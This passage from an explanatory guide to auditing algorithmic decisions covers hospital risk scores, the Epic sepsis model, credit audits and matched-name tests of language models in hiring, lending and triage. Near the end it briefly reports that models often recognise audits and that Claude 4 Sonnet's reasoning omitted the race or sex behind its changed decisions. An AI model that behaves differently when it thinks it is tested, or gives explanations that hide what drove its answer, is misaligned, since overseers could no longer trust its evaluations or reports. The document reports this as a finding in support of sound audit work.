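To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so the second figure does not show the effect of choosing a better target. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda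 and Ruiu, 2026) presents it that way, as commentators often do. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, and the results better indicate what a developer could achieve.

| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
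| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one. The new model captured less of the spending and more of the illness.

The vendor had reasonable grounds for using cost as the target. Insurers record it precisely, the programme exists partly to save money, and others in the industry did the same. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of health, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer of them. But that flaw would probably make Black patients look healthier than they are, so it does not explain the gap.

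Doctors had the final say for most candidates, but they corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess to 7,758.

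Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to ask who chose the target, what alternatives the institution considered, and why the proxy represents the real goal. An auditor could ask the same questions about hiring, where pymetrics used a candidate's resemblance to current employees as a proxy for doing the job well.

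### Checking a sepsis model at new hospitals

Even a model with a sensible target may work less well outside the hospitals where its developer tested it. An external validation tests a model on patients from other sites. The best-known recent examples concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

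Andrew Wong and others published an external validation of the Epic sepsis model in 2021, and other teams followed. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two county emergency departments. Validations generally report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results for the first Epic model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so at worst it did no better than guessing.

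One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a later alert adds little. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed this and other criticisms. Each hospital can adjust the new version using data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently. Both scored patients every 15 minutes, and the researchers ignored any score produced after sepsis began. To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the new model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

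| Health system | Visits | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's new sepsis model beat the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old model had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the visits it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own tests of the new model had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Those figures were roughly right on average, but they would still have misled individual hospitals. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40 per cent of its cases.

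The Michigan results also show that a model's flags are less often right when a condition is rarer. The model's sensitivity and specificity there were 60 and 83 per cent, almost the same as those of the invented model in the first table. But only 13 per cent of its flags were right, compared with 30 per cent for the invented model, because sepsis occurred in 4.1 per cent of visits instead of 10. The result is worse when each score is counted separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Staff would then have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

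The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 30.1 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If these cases count as missed, the model gave warning of about 42 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 48 to 54 per cent elsewhere.

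The study's definition of sepsis has a weakness similar to that of the cost target. It counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody noticed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained the second version on the same consensus definition, known as Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model worked unusually badly for any race, sex or age group, after adjusting for how common sepsis was in each. That is reassuring about recognised cases, but if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, neither the model nor this audit would detect it.

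Models can also get worse after launch, which researchers call drift. Patients change, hospitals adopt new treatments, and staff react to the model itself. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help get the patient recorded as a sepsis case and make the alert look correct. Early treatment can also prevent the illness, so that a good warning is counted as a false positive. Wong and colleagues give two reasons to think the first effect was small. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the switch, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model.

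Their data cover only the first two to 17 months after each launch, so they are weak evidence of how the model will perform years later. A hospital that wants to detect drift has to repeat the measurement. Many health systems never measure performance at all. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, years after the first poor results.

### Rejected applicants have no outcome

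A hospital usually learns what happened to patients its model did not flag, because it keeps treating them, but a lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this gap in the lender's data the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender approves 600, of whom 540 repay and 60 default. No one observes whether the other 400 would have repaid. Since the model predicts default, a false positive is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 of them. The auditor can count the 60 false negatives, who are the approved applicants who defaulted, but can't tell what share they make up of all the applicants who would default. That share is 100 per cent if every rejected applicant would have repaid and 13 per cent (60 of 460) if none would have.

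The usual way to fill the gap is reject inference, which estimates how the rejected applicants would have behaved. In its simplest form, the auditor trains a model on the 600 approved applicants and applies it to the other 400. If it predicts that 20 per cent would default, the lender wrongly rejected 320 people. This assumes that rejected applicants repay as often as approved applicants with the same recorded characteristics. With $X$ for those characteristics and $y$ for repayment,

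$$P(\text{approved} \mid X, y) = P(\text{approved} \mid X)$$

The assumption fails if the lender knew something the data do not contain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives the example of staff who reject an applicant with a court judgment for debt despite a good score. If staff used such knowledge and 50 per cent of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the lender wrongly rejected 200 people instead of 320. The 600 repayment records are the same in both cases. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on trading that reviews this literature, reports that Crook and Banasik tested the assumption in 2004 and found it held only under narrow conditions.

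Agreement between two models, or between a model and a lender, is not evidence that either is right. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scoring model for small businesses in Malaysia, trained on approved applicants. Its developers ran it on 264 rejected applicants, and it rated 256 as high risk, eight as medium and none as low. They concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But they had no repayment data for the 264, so the test shows only that the model agrees with the lender's past decisions.

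More elaborate corrections allow rejection to depend on the risk of default itself. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines one such correction, applied in 2013 to data from a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. Its author, who had worked on the original analysis, reproduced that analysis and concluded that the data could not identify what the method was supposed to correct. An auditor who uses such a correction will get a number that looks precise but rests mostly on assumptions.

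Auditors can also compare similar applicants whom the lender treated differently. If one loan officer is more lenient than another, the extra applicants the lenient officer approves show how some of those the stricter officer rejected might have repaid. This method fails for groups in which the lender approves nobody. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the online lender LendingClub in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. About 46 per cent of all applicants had a credit score below 660, and none of them received a loan. Reweighting the approved borrowers can't show how these applicants would have repaid.

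The most reliable remedy is to accept a few people at random, as Bana proposed for hiring. Suppose the lender in the example approves a random 40 of the 400 applicants it would have rejected, and 12 default. The estimated default rate among the rejected is then 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points either way. The number wrongly rejected is probably between 224 and 336, whereas without the random approvals it could be anywhere from 0 to 400. The 12 defaults cost the lender money, which helps explain why auditors usually have to rely on assumptions instead. They should at least report how much the answer changes under different assumptions.

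### Guessing race from surname and address

Outside mortgage lending, US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race. Auditors of credit cards and personal loans therefore estimate it, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

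If half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the method gives the applicant a 75 per cent chance of being Black. Auditors either use that probability as a weight or assign each person the most likely race.

Errors in estimates of race mix the groups together and tend to shrink the measured gap between them. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of Black and 70 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.71. If only 70 per cent of those the auditor labels Black are Black, and 10 per cent of those labelled white are Black, the measured approval rates are 56 and 68 per cent. The ratio becomes 0.82, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. This assumes that mislabelling is random within each race. But a Black applicant in a mostly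 white suburb is more likely to be mislabelled, and may also differ in income from other Black applicants, so the size of the error is hard to predict.

### What lending audits have found

The New York State Department of Financial Services began investigating the Apple Card after a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter in November 2019 that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, made the credit decisions. The department published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

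The investigators interviewed complainants, read several thousand pages of records and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They used regression to estimate whether sex made a difference among otherwise similar applicants. The regulator cleared the bank because men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank could also explain each decision that had drawn a complaint. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service, including a policy, already dropped, that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit limits.

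The result is good evidence that the bank did not hold women to a different standard. It does not show whether the bank's model predicted women's repayment correctly, because the report compares credit decisions and gives no repayment figures. If a model doesn't use sex, a regression that accounts for all of its inputs should show no effect of sex, even if the model systematically overestimates women's risk.

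In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) made this criticism of regression audits and compared the lender's profits across groups instead of its decisions. They studied 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through a US online platform that approves and prices loans with no human involvement. If a lender sets interest rates that match each borrower's risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. A group that yields unusually high profits is probably paying too much.

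They did not simply compare default rates, because these can differ between groups even under a fair rule. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk near 2 per cent and most in another have a risk near 8 per cent, the second group will default about four times as often, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

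Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women were paying too much, and Black borrowers were getting favourable terms. Coots and colleagues considered whether the lender had deliberately sought lower returns from safer borrowers, but its target returns were higher for men and Black borrowers. The gaps also remained in a simulation where nobody shopped around for a better offer.

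The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same inputs. The substitute overestimated the risk of default for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. The lender's own model appears to have made the same errors, since at any given interest rate women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white borrowers. Adding sex and estimated race to the substitute corrected its calibration, but would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. The lender could not adopt this correction because US fair lending law forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way.

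The race estimates came from surnames and addresses, so they have the errors described above. The researchers repeated the analysis using each person's most likely race and got similar results, but both versions rely on the same estimates. The more serious limit is that profits can be measured only on loans the lender made. A lender could turn away creditworthy Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans perfectly, and pass the test. Coots and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about pricing, and their finding that Black borrowers got favourable rates does not show that Black applicants had a fair chance of approval.

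Fewer US regulators may now look for such disparities. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has joined other federal agencies in no longer pursuing claims over neutral policies with unequal effects. Some states are moving toward more enforcement. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to increase it.

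Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, announced in the Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects and penalised applicants for the average default rate at their college, which hurt Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest trained models on its staff's arbitrary, discretionary decisions. A model trained on such decisions learns whom the staff approved, which may differ from who would repay. The decisions are still tempting to use because they exist even for rejected applicants, who have no repayment record. Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and to report regularly to the state on its compliance.

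## Evidence from matched test applications

In a matched test, an auditor writes cases that are identical except for one trait, sends them to a system and looks for changes in the result. Since nothing else differs, a consistent change must be an effect of the trait. New York's regulator needed regression to compare the men and women who applied for the Apple Card because no two real applicants are alike. A matched test requires only black-box access, and the auditor doesn't have to know the race or sex of any real applicant, so outsiders can run one fairly easily.

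### How to run the test

The auditor first chooses a trait and a way to signal it. For race and sex, the signal is usually a name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used a first name only if more than 90 per cent of the people who have it are of one race. A signal can fail to convey the intended trait, so it is worth checking. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked the models they were testing to guess each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90 per cent of the guesses matched the intended group.

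The auditor then builds each pair by copying a file, changing the name in one copy and removing anything that contradicts the new name. Gaebler and colleagues also changed pronouns and colleges, and deleted mentions of a husband or wife. The auditor submits the two copies separately. A recruiter would notice two nearly identical CVs, so experiments on people usually vary the other details at random. A language model can process each request without access to earlier ones, so the rest of the text can be identical in both copies.

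Finally, the auditor counts the pairs that the system treated differently. Suppose an auditor sends 500 pairs to a CV-screening tool, and in 460 of them both copies get the same answer. In the other 40, the tool advances only one copy, which has name A in 30 pairs and name B in 10. Write $b$ and $c$ for those two counts and $n$ for the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{30-10}{500} = 0.04 \qquad z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.2$$

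The net gap is 4 percentage points in favour of name A. The formula for $z$, known as McNemar's test, excludes the 460 pairs with equal results. If the name made no difference, each of the other 40 pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, and a 30 to 10 split would be rare. The $z$ of 3.2 is well above the usual threshold of 1.96.

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the tool advanced 250 of the 500 copies with name A and 230 of the 500 with name B. If these were 1,000 unrelated applicants, the z-test for hiring records would give a z-score of only 1.3, which is not significant. The impact ratio would be 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule.

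The net gap can also understate how often the name mattered. The answer changed in 40 pairs, or 8 per cent. If 20 had changed in each direction, the gap would have been zero, even though just as many decisions changed. Some changes may be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. An auditor can measure the noise by sending the same file twice, and can reduce it by lowering the model's randomness setting.

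### The human baseline

Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 invented applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Most jobs received eight applications, four with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones. The researchers assigned schooling and work history at random, so the two groups were alike on average. They then monitored phone numbers and e-mail addresses for 30 days. Bommasani and colleagues later used this experiment as a comparison for pymetrics.

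Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The ratio is 0.92, so these employers as a group would pass the four-fifths rule even though the names caused the gap. Title VII still forbids treating applicants differently because of their perceived race, however small the effect on selection rates. A gap in favour of Black applicants raises the same problem.

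Kline and colleagues found that white applicants received 9 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants. They cite a review of earlier experiments in which the difference was typically 36 per cent, and suggest that very large companies may discriminate less.

Discrimination also varied widely between companies. The worst fifth of employers accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one. Men and women had equal contact rates overall only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), used the same data to grade individual firms.

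Kline and colleagues could not tell whether a person or a program had rejected an application. But the gaps varied little with the software company behind an employer's hiring website, so screening algorithms probably don't explain the differences between firms. The 2.1-point gap they found is therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, benchmark for human recruiters.

### Language models as recruiters

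A language model can assess a CV from a written instruction, without training on an employer's past decisions. It can also assess thousands of applications cheaply, so researchers have repeated the name experiment many times since 2023.

One of the best-known studies, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), found a bias similar to that found in humans. It tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons and put Black men at the greatest disadvantage, according to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

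Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite in chat models from the same period. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and made eight versions of each of 801 files, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated every version from 1 to 5. On average, the models gave women moderately higher ratings than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The researchers ran further checks only on GPT-3.5, where the pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

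These models are now several generations old. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. The table gives the results for five of them.

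| Model | Released | Net gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | None significant |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | None significant |

GPT-3.5 was the only one of the 14 models that favoured white names, and it did so by about as much as the human recruiters. Each of the others favoured Black names or had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete data favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

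Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back, but they didn't test this explanation. A model can respond to the names and still have a net gap near zero. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 15 per cent, but changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

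The panel contains many small, cheap models. An employer with thousands of CVs to screen might well choose one, but the results may not hold for larger or newer models.

### Why the hiring studies disagree

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minority applicants. The studies used different versions of the model and differed in almost every other detail. Gao's group asked for a yes or no on short invented profiles for entry-level jobs, while Gaebler's group asked for a summary and a rating of long real files for teaching jobs. Nobody can tell from the two studies which of these differences reversed the result.

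Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed such details one at a time. They used CVs from the information technology sector and told the models in every request not to discriminate. With no information about the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no bias. When the researchers added Meta's name, a location and text about company culture from its careers page, all three models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all the models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

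The gap remained about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed the obvious explanation, the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page. The cause is therefore unknown, and an auditor can't predict how a model will behave with a particular employer's instructions from a test that leaves them out.

The measured gap also depends on whether the model ranks candidates or answers yes or no. Suppose a name adds a tiny amount to a model's score for every CV. If the model ranks two otherwise identical CVs, the one with the favoured name always ranks higher. If it answers yes or no, the name changes the decision only for candidates very close to the cut-off, perhaps one in a hundred. A tool could therefore favour one group in nearly all comparisons and still have a net gap of one percentage point. Wilson and Caliskan's 85 per cent measures how often one group came out ahead, not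 by how much, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.1 points for human recruiters.

A model's cut-off can hide bias for the same reason. If the model accepts or rejects nearly everyone, few pairs can receive different decisions. Under the top-10-per-cent rule, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every candidate, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version to measure bias.

Asking for a salary instead of a decision can even reverse the direction of the difference. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models what the candidate should earn. Every model gave higher estimates for men, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the CVs also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the men's and "empathetic" in the women's. In a smaller test with the same wording in both versions, the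 male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An auditor who changes several cues at once has to separate them in this way before attributing the effect to sex.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) offers the most sceptical reading of this literature. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models to test whether this reversal also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. They changed only the applicant's name and fixed their main test in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.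 Their method did detect artificial disparities of known size that they had planted, so the null result was not simply due to a method unable to detect disparities.

The models did favour whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any effect of race or sex in the study. An auditor who always lists the white name first could easily mistake it for racial bias, so auditors should run each ranking in both orders.

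Vohra and Ravikiran's null result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' result. Vohra and Ravikiran spread their requests over five models and three fields, so they probably had too few per comparison to detect a gap of one point, while Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for each model. Together, the newer studies suggest that names alone have small effects on recent models in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks's larger gaps are more worrying because their requests were closer to what an employer would write, although even these left out a detailed job description.

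### Mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), an early study of lending, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo was asked whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and set their interest rates 0.35 points higher. Being Black reduced the chance of approval as much as having a credit score about 120 points lower. The gap was widest for applicants with weak credit.

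In that test the application stated the applicant's race outright, which a lender's application would not normally do. When only names signaled race, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points. When the only signal was a city, there was no significant gap in approvals and a very small one in interest rates. These smaller gaps are closer to what a real lender's system might produce.

Bowen and colleagues tested seven other models available in April 2024, all now outdated. All seven recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the smaller version of Llama 3, which approved every application and so showed no racial difference in approvals. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74 per cent of those about a Black applicant. An auditor who discards unanswered requests would miss that difference.

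A more recent test, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), changed the neighbourhood instead of the applicant. It took real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and paired each with a copy that gave the figures for a mostly white area of similar average income in the same city. The 8,373 pairs were given to four small open models, three of which rejected the originals significantly more often than the copies in most of the groups and states tested. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which rejected 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0 per cent of the copies.

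The sample partly explains this gap. Agarwal and colleagues used only applications that real lenders had rejected, and Bowen and colleagues had found larger disparities among risky loans. The areas' incomes also differed slightly. But these factors can't explain the whole pattern. The model here, Llama 3.1 8B, favoured Black names more than any other model in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. A vendor therefore can't use a good result in one field as evidence about another.

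The fourth model, Mistral 7B, treated the two versions almost equally when deciding whether to approve. But when it rejected both, it usually gave more reasons for rejecting the version from the minority area. An applicant who is given more reasons has more to fix before applying again, so an auditor who looks only at approvals would miss this burden.

These studies also found different effects from instructing a model to be fair. Adding the words "use no bias" removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut its interest rate gap by about 60 per cent. Similar instructions did not prevent the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, and made the disparity worse in some of Agarwal and colleagues' tests. A deployer who adds such an instruction needs to run the matched test again.

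### Emergency patients

Researchers test medical models with vignettes, short descriptions of a patient. In the largest such test, in 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

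Who benefits is harder to judge in health care than in hiring, where every applicant wants to be chosen. Faster treatment may help a patient, but an unnecessary procedure can harm one. The matched test shows that the model's answer changed with the patient's description, but deciding which answer was right requires a doctor or a clinical guideline. Some traits may justify a different answer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which covers ten models for children's emergency care, varies how the patient arrived and how often they had visited before, and either could be medically relevant.

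In newer tests, models still react to a patient's sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of answers, depending on the model. These figures count changes in both directions and may include some noise, so they don't measure the size of any bias against women or men. The same review describes an audit that checked its results against what happened to patients and found harmful changes in priority for people who were homeless or had a psychiatric history, but none linked to race.

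*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) combines the matched test with an outcome audit. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from real emergency visits, swapping the patient's sex within each pair, and collected 374,275 answers from five models. They also compared the models' ratings with hospital admissions. The ratings could be well calibrated within each sex and still move in a consistent direction after a swap, which an auditor with only the outcome data would have missed.

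### Bias that a name swap can't reveal

A matched test gives strong evidence of cause, but only for the signal the auditor changed. A name can suggest wealth or education as well as race. Kline and colleagues tested for this by comparing names within each racial group and found no significant differences in contact rates, which suggests that employers were mostly responding to race. Auditors who use colleges or neighbourhoods as signals have more alternative explanations to rule out.

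The test also holds constant the other ways real applicants' files differ. The pymetrics models never received names, so swapping names would have changed nothing, yet the models still had adverse impact against Black applicants. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left.

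An auditor can try to catch this by varying other details. Karvonen and Marks left out names and listed candidates as members of the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. But the auditor still has to decide which details an employer may legitimately consider, because the test results can't determine that.

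Reading a model's explanations cannot replace matched tests. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, so their answers are weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested recognised an undisguised audit nearly every time.

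For a deployer, the main limitation is that all these tests of language models used the researchers' own instructions, and none followed an application through an employer's or hospital's process. A vendor may add its own instructions and cut-offs, and Karvonen and Marks's results show how much those can matter. An auditor should therefore send the matched pairs through the product as the deployer has set it up. Even then, the test won't show what a recruiter does with the tool's answer.

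## Experiments with the people who review the system

When a system informs or recommends, the decision also depends on the person who reviews its output, so an audit of the model alone is incomplete. The reviewer may correct a biased model's errors, pass them on or add new ones. The doctors who reviewed the cost-based model's candidates for extra care barely changed the racial mix, but the hospital's records don't show why. Experimenters can find out more, because they control the advice and know when it is wrong.

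### Too much trust and too little

Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. A recruiter who turns away a good applicant because of a low score makes an error of commission. A nurse who overlooks a sick patient because no alert sounded makes an error of omission.

People also dismiss good advice, often because of false alarms. Researchers call this disuse or algorithm aversion. For example, nurses have good reason to start ignoring sepsis alerts if most of the alerts they get are false.

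The same reviewers can follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but the cadets were not much more willing to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

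### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*) tested whether people correct a biased CV screener, using 528 US adults from an online panel. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other raters had judged these four men's work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

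Participants first chose candidates without help, then chose three more times with advice from a simulated tool. The advice was balanced in one round, moderately biased in another, and limited to candidates of one race in a third. The researchers based the moderate bias on real embedding models like those Wilson and Caliskan had tested. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got the majority. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

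| Advice from the tool | How often the tool favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

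Participants followed the moderately biased tool almost exactly and the extremely biased one only slightly less closely. Those who distrusted the advice were only somewhat less influenced by it. When the tool recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its advice poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates.

The four good CVs were close to interchangeable, so participants could use the tool to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiters would choose a worse candidate because a tool recommended them. Professionals might also read more carefully than the participants, who picked the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original trials. The researchers discarded those trials. But even a professional couldn't detect the bias from the five CVs on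 the screen, because all four qualified candidates deserved an interview and no single recommendation was a mistake. Detecting it requires counting across many decisions.

Professionals with money at stake relied on advice much less. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre first had more than 500 Italians and Germans act as applicants. They added numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and were paid according to how one of their choices had performed.

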